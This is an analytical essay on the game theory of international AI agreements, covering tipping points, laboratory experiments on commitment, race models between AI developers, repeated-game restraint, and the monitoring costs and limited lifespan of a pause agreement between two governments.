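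Internet engineers face a version of this problem because nobody can order networks to adopt a better design. They call a technology incrementally deployable if early adopters benefit from it before everyone else has it. Avramopoulos (2018), in *On incremental deployability*, argues that fundamental changes to the internet usually aren't incrementally deployable, and that institutions for making commitments could help where software can't. In his analysis, the possibility of committing can lead a group to a better outcome even if nobody commits to a particular choice.

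Conditional pledges are less useful for a public good with many contributors. Suppose each of the ten states that can pay 5 to give everyone 2 promises to contribute only if all the others do. If the tenth refuses, the other nine are supposed to do nothing and get nothing, but they would get 13 each by going ahead without it. Knowing this, the tenth can stay out and get 18 instead of 15. The threat to abandon the project is believable only in a group so small that if any member left, the rest would do better to stop, as in the three-member agreement.

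Two rivals are the easiest case, because neither can free ride on a third. A conditional pledge between the United States and China would still depend on whether each could see that the other had met the condition.

### What happens in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people choose a tipping game when they have the option. Their 2015 working paper, which the *Journal of the European Economic Association* published in 2017, reports results from 300 students in 60 groups of five. Forty of the groups held four public votes on which of two games to play, and played the chosen game for five rounds after each vote.

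In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma, each player got 10 if all contributed and 5 if nobody did, but a player always got 3 more by not contributing. In the second, players who didn't contribute got nothing from those who did, so contributing was the better choice once enough others had contributed. One set of groups could choose a tipping game that also gave each player 10 if all contributed, with a tipping point of two other contributors. Eleven of the 20 groups chose it at once, and the other nine switched at the next vote.

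Another 20 groups chose between the prisoner's dilemma and an inferior tipping game, in which full cooperation gave a payoff of 8 and the tipping point was three other contributors. All 20 started with the prisoner's dilemma, presumably attracted by the possible payoff of 10. Contributions in that game fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the last. Ten groups never tried the tipping game. The other ten eventually did, and they were contributing fully by the end of every phase in which they played it.

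The groups that cooperated better in the prisoner's dilemma were slower to leave it, so their moderate early success left them worse off in the end. One player who never tried the alternative recommended the prisoner's dilemma to future groups and wished them more cooperative partners. The MARPOL negotiators may have made the same mistake for half a century. The equivalent for AI might be a long attempt to negotiate an ideal limit on dangerous capabilities when a cruder rule about equipment would have been easier to enforce.

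The remaining 20 groups had to play both games before any public vote, so players had no signal of what the others intended. Five groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game, and none of the five ever voted for it afterwards. A failed first attempt at an AI agreement could likewise discourage governments from trying again.

The 2019 experiment tested the entry-into-force clause. Players chose whether to link a public good to trade. Members traded freely only with each other, and outsiders retaliated. Retaliation makes tipping harder because a state that joins early loses its trade with everyone still outside. In the model with retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so staying out is risk-dominant. In groups of five, a player needed three others to join for joining to be worthwhile when trade was valuable, and all four when it was less valuable.

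In one version, a single player could impose the link on the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. When trade was less valuable, all 20 groups in the first version tried the link, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. In the second version, only 8 of 20 groups adopted the link at the first vote, but 15 eventually did, and nearly all their members contributed. When trade was more valuable, the two versions did about equally well overall.

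In a third version of the experiment, a majority could adopt the link but nobody had to contribute afterwards. Groups did no better than when one player decided, so a voting threshold alone didn't help. The improvement came from the assurance that members would contribute. Governments can't get quite the same assurance, because no experimenter can hold them to their commitments. In a true tipping game they need less of it, because a state that believes the others will comply wants to comply too.

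### How large does the minority have to be?

The best-known figure for how large a committed minority must be to tip a group is 25%. It comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which reports an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a photograph of a face and tried to give it the same name, earning money if they matched and losing some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name, varying their number from group to group.

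In the five groups where this minority made up less than a quarter, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group. In the five groups where the minority made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

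The researchers don't expect 25% to apply everywhere, and their own model gives a smaller figure when people have short memories. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), other estimates of the critical mass run from 3.5% to 40%. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) adds group discussions to a model of this kind and finds that a very small minority can be enough if people are reluctant to change their views.

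A more basic problem with applying the figure to AI diplomacy is that nobody in the naming game gained by using a name that others didn't. The minority had to change the others' habits, but it didn't have to overcome an incentive to deviate. The players also counted equally, whereas a quarter of the world's governments might adopt a limit on frontier training when none of them could exceed it anyway.

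Threshold models predict behavior well when researchers know the payoffs. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, correctly predicted whether a norm would change in 96% of their experimental societies. When the participants could choose the penalty for breaking with the majority, they set it so high that they kept following norms that had become harmful. Heavy penalties for leaving an AI agreement could likewise keep its members following outdated rules.

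### Developers who copy each other

AI companies may copy whatever seems to work for their competitors without calculating what everyone else will do. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through this kind of imitation. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) proposed applying it to AI races, and *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced the basic model.

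*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with 100 developers who race each other in pairs for a prize. Safe developers take every precaution, which costs money and time. Unsafe developers take none and work 1.5 times as fast, but risk a disaster that would wipe out all their gains. Now and then, one developer compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The chance of copying is 73% if the other earns 1 unit more and 95% if it earns 3 more. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random.

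The table shows the payoffs at four levels of risk and leaves out small earnings along the way. A safe developer that wins alone would get a payoff of 1. The model averages the prize over the time taken to win it, so unsafe developers that avoid disaster earn 1.5 times as much because they win sooner.

| Chance of disaster | T | C | P | S | Better for both | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
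| 20% | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 | Safe | Safe |

Suppose half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. At a 70% risk of disaster, safe developers have an average payoff of 0.25 and unsafe ones about 0.34, so more developers copy the unsafe ones. At 80%, the unsafe average falls to about 0.23 and safety spreads. This comparison is again the test for risk dominance. If unsafe developers work s times as fast, safety is better for both when the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, but it spreads only when the chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

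Between the two limits, developers need some outside pressure to be safe. In this range the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67% and a stag hunt above that. Below 33%, caution is wasteful in the model. According to the summary of these results in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a regulator that punished all unsafe work would help at intermediate risks but suppress useful innovation at low ones. To punish unsafe work only where that helps, the regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance, and it usually knows neither early in a technology's life.

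Han and colleagues propose voluntary commitments instead. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe. Either one may refuse and take risks without penalty, but a developer that agrees and then cheats faces a sanction from its partner or from an outside institution. The sanction slows the cheater down, and if the partner imposes it, the partner slows down too.

The arrangement works because developers who are willing to commit act safely only with others who commit. A developer that refuses therefore can't exploit a safe rival for T, so it chooses between P for refusing and C for committing. At a 50% risk, P is 0.38 and C is 0.50, so it has reason to commit. At a 20% risk, P is 0.60 and C is still 0.50, so it refuses, which in this model is better for both developers. A regulator doesn't have to estimate the risk, because developers decide for themselves whether to commit. The sanction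 still has to deter developers from committing and then cheating. At a 50% risk, it must reduce a cheater's payoff by more than 0.25, the difference between T and C.

This argument for conditional pledges depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, only the careless developer loses its gains. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) defends this assumption on the grounds that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users than climate risk does. This seems reasonable for a company that releases a faulty medical product. But if the disaster could kill people who had no part in the race, hardly anyone would accept a 20% chance of it for the sake of innovation, and letting developers refuse a safety commitment would be much harder to defend.

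Imitation also requires many players and repeated experience. Developers can learn from each other's product failures, but states will not be able to watch several AI catastrophes and copy the states that survived. The model is therefore more informative about ordinary safety practices among many companies than about two governments deciding whether to race to superintelligence.

### Which AI commitments could tip?

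Shared technical standards are the clearest case in which early adopters could tip the rest. If several large markets accept the same safety tests, a developer can test a model once and sell it in all of them, and each additional country that accepts the tests makes passing them more valuable. Restricting market access could have a similar effect. A group of countries could admit only AI products that meet its rules, as ports admitted only tankers with separate ballast tanks. The group would need enough customers to make compliance worthwhile, so a few large economies would matter more than dozens of small ones.

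An AI model can be dangerous even if it is never sold, because a company can use an unsafe system in its own research and an army can use one itself. Rules on market access would influence what developers release but could miss systems they build and don't release. Rules on equipment reach further if every large project needs the same few kinds of chips, since a manufacturer might prefer to put a required safety feature in every chip rather than make two versions.

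Whether early adopters could tip other governments into reporting incidents depends on who receives the reports. Warnings about dangerous systems are worth more when more governments contribute, but if every government receives all the warnings, each does best by listening and reporting nothing. Sharing reports only with governments that also report would turn this public good into a tipping game. But members might be unwilling to withhold warnings from outsiders whose accidents could harm everyone.

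A pause is the hardest case for tipping, because each state that pauses makes racing more attractive to the rest instead of less. In an example with invented numbers, ten equally capable states race for a prize worth 10, and the winner has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every state loses 150. When all ten race, each expects 1 from the prize. When five have stopped, the others expect 2 each, and when eight have stopped, the last two expect 5 each. None of them can remove the danger by stopping, because another state will finish anyway.

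The incentives reverse only for the last racer. It could win the whole 10, but it would also face an expected loss of 15, which it could avoid by stopping. A complete pause is therefore stable in this example, but five or even eight early adopters do nothing to bring it about. If each state stood to lose 50 in the catastrophe instead of 150, the last racer would continue too, and the pause wouldn't be stable.

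Governments could attach trade restrictions to a pause, as the Montreal Protocol did to its limits on CFCs, or offer access to chips as a reward for joining. Neither would do much to persuade a state that expected to dominate its rivals by racing alone. The entry-into-force clause for a pause should require ratification by every state able to build frontier AI, which would let any one of them block it. If there are only two such states, this is an ordinary bilateral treaty. If a third later developed the capability, the first two would need a clause that let them suspend the pause until it joined.

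## Does repeated interaction sustain restraint?

Two governments that hold back this year will face the same choice next year, and each can base its decision on what it saw the other do. Racing while the other holds back may still bring the largest immediate gain, but a government that does so has to expect the other to race for years in response. In a prisoner's dilemma, this expected loss may be the only thing that sustains an agreement.

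### One good year against many bad ones

Suppose two governments play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 every year, with no fixed end. Each follows a grim trigger, which means that it restrains until it sees the other race and then races ever after. Let δ be the discount factor. A government that keeps the agreement gets C every year, which is worth C / (1 − δ) today. One that cheats gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

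δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the agreement holds only if the discount factor is at least 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. At 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and cheating is worth about 5.7, so the agreement fails. The threat to race if the other side cheats is believable because a government whose rival is racing gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

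A "year" here means the time between cheating and the response. If the response takes several years, the discount factor for that whole period must be at least 0.5 to deter cheating. A government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would be deterred by a response after six years (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but not after seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

The agreement also needs to be open-ended. If both governments know that it expires after 2039, neither has anything to lose by racing in 2039, so both will. Nothing they do in 2038 can then affect 2039, so both race in 2038 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so both race from the start. A pause with a published restart date, like the one in Plan A, has this weakness if each year's game is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, restraint can be an equilibrium even in the last year, so a known end date doesn't cause this problem. An uncertain end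 date does much less harm. If the game has a 10% chance each year of ending for outside reasons, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes an effective 0.81, which is still well above the minimum needed to sustain restraint.

If players are patient enough, almost any other pattern of play can also be an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player averages more than it could secure against a rival trying to minimize its payoff. In this game that minimum is 1, since a government that always races never gets less. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published a proof. James Friedman published a proof in 1971 for agreements backed by threats like the grim trigger, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a more general one in 1986.

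Suppose A insists on racing alone every third year, while both restrain in the other two. A averages 3.67 and B averages 2. B would prefer equal terms, but 2 is better than the 1 it would get if both raced, so a patient B could accept this deal indefinitely. The governments could also take turns racing alone and average 2.5 each, or both could race forever, which is an equilibrium at any discount factor. The folk theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes they will reach.

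Repetition still makes restraint more attractive. If each government chooses once between the grim trigger and racing forever, the repeated game is a stag hunt. At a discount factor of 0.9, the average yearly payoffs for T, C, P and S are 1.4, 3, 1 and 0.9. A government then needs to be only about 6% sure that its rival has chosen the grim trigger for the expected payoff from doing the same to at least match that from racing. At a discount factor of 0.6 it needs to be 50% sure, and at 0.5 it needs to be certain.

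### When cheating can end the game

The grim trigger assumes that the victim will be able to respond. A government that cheats on an AI agreement might instead gain a lead that its rival can never make up. Suppose a year of racing alone wins decisively with probability p, and the winner then gets 5 every year for good. Otherwise the rival responds, and both get 1 a year. The punishment now arrives only with probability 1 − p, so the condition becomes

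δ(1 − p) ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint fails once p exceeds about 0.44. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has a good estimate of p and the payoffs are invented.

Patience hardly helps here, because a government that cares more about the future also values a permanent victory more. Even a government that cares about the distant future as much as the present would cheat if p were above 0.5. The size of the prize matters more than patience. If the winner gets 10 a year instead of 5, restraint at a discount factor of 0.9 fails once p exceeds about 0.20.

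Repetition can also let danger build up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each player earns 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. A single round poses no dilemma, because unsafe play always earns more and two players do better when both are unsafe. But each player's unsafe choices accumulate into a risk of losing everything it has earned. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the probability of avoiding disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

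### Two companies and a moving safety line

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximizing companies would do this without a government making them.

In the model, each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Development has no direct cost. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while both companies' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable company is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk grows with that company's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends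 both companies' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold catches up.

A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh's example sets α at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and the discount rate at 3, all per unit of time. If one unit is ten years, a company's own racing raises its profits at 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers them at 10% a year, and both discount the future at 30% a year.

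The risk of disaster changes as the companies move away from the safety line, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant risk that would make racing from the safety line as valuable as it is under the changing risk. If one unit of time is ten years, the risk in their example starts at zero and reaches about 3% a year after one year of racing and about 16% a year after five. The effective hazard is 0.9 per unit, or 9% a year. It gives more weight to risk in the near future because the companies care more about the near future.

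Two cutoffs determine what the companies can sustain. The lower one is the extra profit growth each company gets when both race instead of pace. Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, so this extra growth is (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing forever is worth more than pacing forever. A company can secure the racing payoff by itself, since a rival can't overtake it and a slower rival only leaves it better off. No promise to pace forever can therefore hold when the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

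The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This is more than (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits either way. In return, the leader avoids the danger until its rival catches up. Slowing is worthwhile only if the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

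| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, the companies are in the middle region. If they start level on the safety line, joint pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit and joint racing is worth 0.3448, so both prefer joint pacing.

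Suppose one company has a small lead and is exactly on the safety line. If it slows to the speed of safety while its rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the ten-year scale. If both then race, the leader has given up its lead for two safe years, and the slowdown is worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start. If the rival instead joined it in pacing once they were level, the slowdown would be worth about 0.37. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do two years later.

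In the pacing equilibrium, the company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it. If the United States were the leader, it could not pace in this way and keep its lead. The laggard has no reason to hold back, because going slower would make waiting less attractive to the leader. Companies that would pace from a better starting point keep racing if they are already far above the safety line, because the wait for safety to catch up is long and dangerous.

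### What favors pacing

Higher risk favors pacing, as in most of the simpler race models, but in a fast-growing industry the risk must be high before pacing is possible. Suppose profits double every year when both companies race, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities. Pacing is then possible only if the effective hazard is at least 0.35 a year, or about a 29% chance of disaster every year. This is an extreme case, partly because the model assumes that profits keep growing at the same rate forever and that companies discount the future faster than profits grow. But it helps explain why an AI company might continue at a level of risk that would horrify most other people.

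Faster safety work has two opposing effects. It makes racing less dangerous, since racers pull away from the safety line more slowly, but it also reduces what they gain over companies that pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to about 0.62, while the upper cutoff falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The hazard is now above the cutoff, so the companies have moved from the middle region to the one where racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is always at least as strong as the first, assuming that risk doesn't rise at an increasing rate with distance from the line. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing company, if the danger grows slowly enough.

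A patient company gives more weight to the later stages of a race, when the risk is highest. If the discount rate in the example falls from 3 to 2, the effective hazard rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff. If the risk were the same at every distance above the line, patience would not affect the effective hazard.

### The threat of future racing

So far, the companies have responded only to their current positions. They could also back pacing with a grim trigger, a threat to race forever if the other company stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the risk never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing forever. The limit on risk is needed to make the threat believable, because above it a company might prefer to slow down rather than punish its rival.

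This condition is easier to meet than the one in the yearly prisoner's dilemma, where restraint had to be valuable enough to outweigh the gain from a year of cheating. In the continuous model, each company sees the other speed up and responds at once, so a cheater has no time to gain an advantage. If companies could hide their progress, a cheater would again have that time.

Threats can't prevent a race if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the companies discount the future heavily enough. They then race forever in every equilibrium that starts with them level on the safety line. In part of the middle region, if the risk is constant above the line and the discount rate plus that risk is less than α, the companies can profit more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This arrangement is self-enforcing because each company tolerates the other's turn knowing its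 own will come, but it is more dangerous than pacing. An agreement that suits both companies might therefore be bad for everyone else.

### If stopping were final

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, starts from these remarks. In its model, two companies advance at the same speed. Each decides only when to stop, and cannot restart. The danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it, so it disappears once both have stopped. Both companies keep profiting from what they have built.

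Suppose two companies are racing and each sees immediately when the other stops. They can't race forever if the danger eventually outweighs the gain from moving ahead of a stationary rival. Once it does, a company whose rival had stopped would stop too, so either can stop first without being left behind, and neither continues past this point. Neither will stop earlier than it would have if its rival had never started.

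These two limits can be close together. In an example from the July 2026 version of Fudenberg and Koh's paper, two manufacturers compete and better technology lowers their costs. With a constant risk of disaster, a company whose rival made no progress would stop after 0.511 units of progress, and competition carries the technology no further than 0.588 units.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reaches a less optimistic conclusion, that companies can be stuck in a race even when they observe each other perfectly. One reason is that a company that slows down in this model can speed up again, and its rival knows it. A government that only cancels its training runs is closer to this model, because it can start them again, whereas one that dismantles its chip factories is closer to the model in which stopping is final. Most proposals for an AI pause are more like cancelling training runs.

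The optimistic result also weakens when companies are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The company that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. If it is faster, both companies eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot the safe limit while waiting for each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 units of time. Two racing companies would last one unit on average before a disaster, so detection can be very slow and still rule out racing forever in this example.

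Distrust does more damage. Suppose each company fears that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2 units, if each thinks the chance that the other is rational is less than about 9%, both race forever in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, racing forever and stopping immediately are both equilibria. At 50%, two rational companies race forever at most about 4% of the time. These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth 10 in the example and an endless race only about 1.2.

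Faster detection can even keep companies that barely trust each other from stopping. When detection is slow, a company loses a lot by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. When detection is a little faster, the company loses little by waiting and would rather see the rival stop first. Since both reason this way, neither stops. If each thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational, they can stop together when the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 units, but not when it is between about 0.56 and 2.3. Below 0.56, a company can stop first without losing too much, because a rational rival will learn of it soon enough.

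### From two companies to two governments

Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in footnotes that their models might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government's motives differ from a company's in ways that could make restraint either easier or harder. A disaster costs the companies in these models only their future profits, whereas a government would also lose citizens and possibly the country. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the players counted such losses. But no company in their models ever wins. Falling behind reduces a company's profits smoothly and indefinitely, and the company can always continue to compete. If a lead could become decisive, a government would have much more to fear from slowing down first.

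The models also have only two players. The argument for stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more players, since each company that stops knows the others will see that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh don't extend the pacing result in the same way.

The model also assumes that safety progress has a fixed speed, g. If companies that slow down move researchers and computing power into safety, g rises, which makes pacing easier to sustain. But some safety research may need the most advanced models, in which case a pause would also slow the progress the companies were waiting for. Another simplification is that both companies can see exactly where the safety line is. Real governments would argue about whether they had already crossed it.

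The model also assumes that a rival's top speed doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this for the United States and China. The newsletter estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't build on American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to train on and fewer proven methods to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

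A small dependence of this kind would change the result of Fudenberg and Koh's example. In it, the leader lost slightly by slowing down because its rival continued at a speed of 1. If the leader's slowdown also cut its rival's speed to less than 0.9, slowing down would be the better choice even if the two raced again as soon as they were level. The leader would then need no promise from its rival. The same reasoning gives some support to ChinaTalk's claim that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

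### Would the victim really punish?

The grim trigger requires a government that discovers cheating to hurt itself as well as the cheater. Suppose A races for a year and B finds out. If B carries out its threat, both will get 1 a year from then on, instead of the 3 they could get by returning to restraint. A can propose this, and B does better to accept. But if A expects B to accept, it gains by cheating, because it gets 5 once and 3 a year afterwards instead of 3 every year. In 1989, Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analyzed which agreements survive when the parties can always renegotiate in this way.

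With AI, the temptation to forgive cheating may be even stronger than the table suggests. A government that responds to cheating by racing also raises its own risk of disaster, so its advisers would have a good argument for another round of talks instead. The cheater's advisers could have predicted that argument beforehand.

Some forgiveness is useful, because governments make mistakes. If there is a 5% chance each year that a false alarm sets off the grim trigger, the agreement in the yearly game is worth about 24 to each side instead of 30. Governments that could talk after a false alarm would avoid most of this loss, but they would need a way to tell a false alarm from a cheater claiming one.

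One solution is a punishment that the victim wants to carry out. Eric van Damme showed in 1989 that penance can work in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After cheating, A must restrain for a year while B races, and then both restrain again. B gets 5 during the penance, so it doesn't want to cancel it. A gets 0 that year but accepts if its discount factor is at least one-third, because cooperation resumes only after the penance is done. Since this punishment is milder than the grim trigger, players must be more patient for it to deter cheating, with a discount factor of at least two-thirds rather than one-half.

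Penance is riskier when a year of racing alone can be decisive. Suppose a side that races alone for a year wins permanently with probability p, and the loser gets 0 from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, penance deters cheating only up to a p of about 0.26, while the grim trigger deters it up to 0.44. A government might also refuse to hold back while a rival it had just cheated raced ahead on advanced AI.

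The pacing equilibrium in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has a similar feature. If one company speeds up and gains a small lead, it then waits while its rival races to catch up, and both resume pacing. Neither has to carry out a threat it would rather abandon. The leader waits because it prefers joint pacing to an endless race, and the rival catches up because that is best for it too. But a company that has gone too far above the safety line won't wait, so this forgiveness works only if the company that sped up slows down early enough.

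## How much monitoring does an agreement need, and how long can it last?

In the previous section's pacing model, companies could see each other's progress as it happened. Real AI companies build models months before they release them, and a government could hide a program for longer. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, so that new capabilities stay hidden and earn nothing for a fixed time after a company develops them.

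As before, joint pacing fails if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff. If the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is so dangerous that a company gains nothing from pulling ahead unseen. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag stays below a limit. This last result assumes that the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff.

The limit exists because a cheater races while its unsuspecting rival keeps pacing. Once the rival finds out, it races too, but only at the same speed, so the cheater keeps its lead and the resulting higher profits until a disaster ends both companies' profits. A longer lag gives the cheater a larger lead and postpones the punishment.

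The limit on the lag can be short. The two cutoffs in the earlier example, on its ten-year scale, are risks of 5% and 10% a year. If the risk is constant whenever a company is above the safety line, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about ten months at a 6% risk, two years at 7% and six years at 9%. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the lag. Racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

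### The least monitoring that deters cheating

In that model, discovery costs nothing and always happens eventually. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan studies two governments, one of which leads the other in AI. Both must pay for monitoring and may still miss a breakout, a secret advance by one party to an agreement.

Each government values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at a further 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These assumptions produce the four payoffs:

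- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, the choice between pausing and racing is a prisoner's dilemma. Under an agreement, both governments pay for monitoring in advance, and each then either pauses or secretly races. If one races, evidence of it turns up at random, an average of m times a month. The other government has a response window of w months in which to act on a finding. If it finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both get P. Otherwise, the cheater gets T and the victim gets S. The threat to restart is believable because the victim gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting.

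If q is the chance of catching a breakout in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so monitoring deters cheating if

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%

The same ratio gave the minimum discount factor for the grim trigger, where punishment was certain but delayed, whereas here it is uncertain.

The chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the average number of findings a month and w is the window in months. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires about 0.032 findings a month. Monitors would then take 31 months on average to find a secret program, far longer than the window. A 32% chance is still enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains only 0.7 if the attempt succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

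Each government must also gain at least as much from the agreement as it loses to monitoring. Joint restraint gives each government 1.5 more than joint racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each one's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither will therefore accept monitoring above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The least monitoring that deters cheating is below this limit at the start, so an agreement is possible.

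A 32% chance of detection deters only governments that weigh the odds as the model assumes. A government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Catching 90% of breakouts within 12 months would take about 0.19 findings a month and cost each government 5.2, more than twice what joint restraint is worth to it.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

American officials preparing the START nuclear treaty in 1989 distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the third to AI by asking how long a follower that cheated would need to catch up with a leader that had paused.

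The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The leader can therefore wait almost a year before restarting and still be ahead.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months in the baseline, which doubles each country's research capacity every year. A follower that breaks out later can therefore cover the same distance faster.

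| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The follower's catch-up time falls to the break-even window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. The visible gap between the countries is the same as on the first day.

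This matters because most of an agreement's benefit comes from the later months of a pause. In Gan's simulations, a full-speed race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months to do safety research, the risk falls to 29%, compared with 27% for a 12-month joint pause. But the leader can't pause alone for longer than 12 months without falling behind. A joint pause of 24 months would reduce the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months would reduce it to 2.3%.

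Those gains rest on the assumption that the first country to build AI better than the top human scientists then ends the danger from the other country's AI, for example by defending against it. If it can't, the other country's AI development remains dangerous after the pause, and a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

### What moves the date

| Change from the baseline | Agreement supportable until |
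|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | Month 25.5 |
| Follower gets 41% of its early progress from copying | Month 2.5 |
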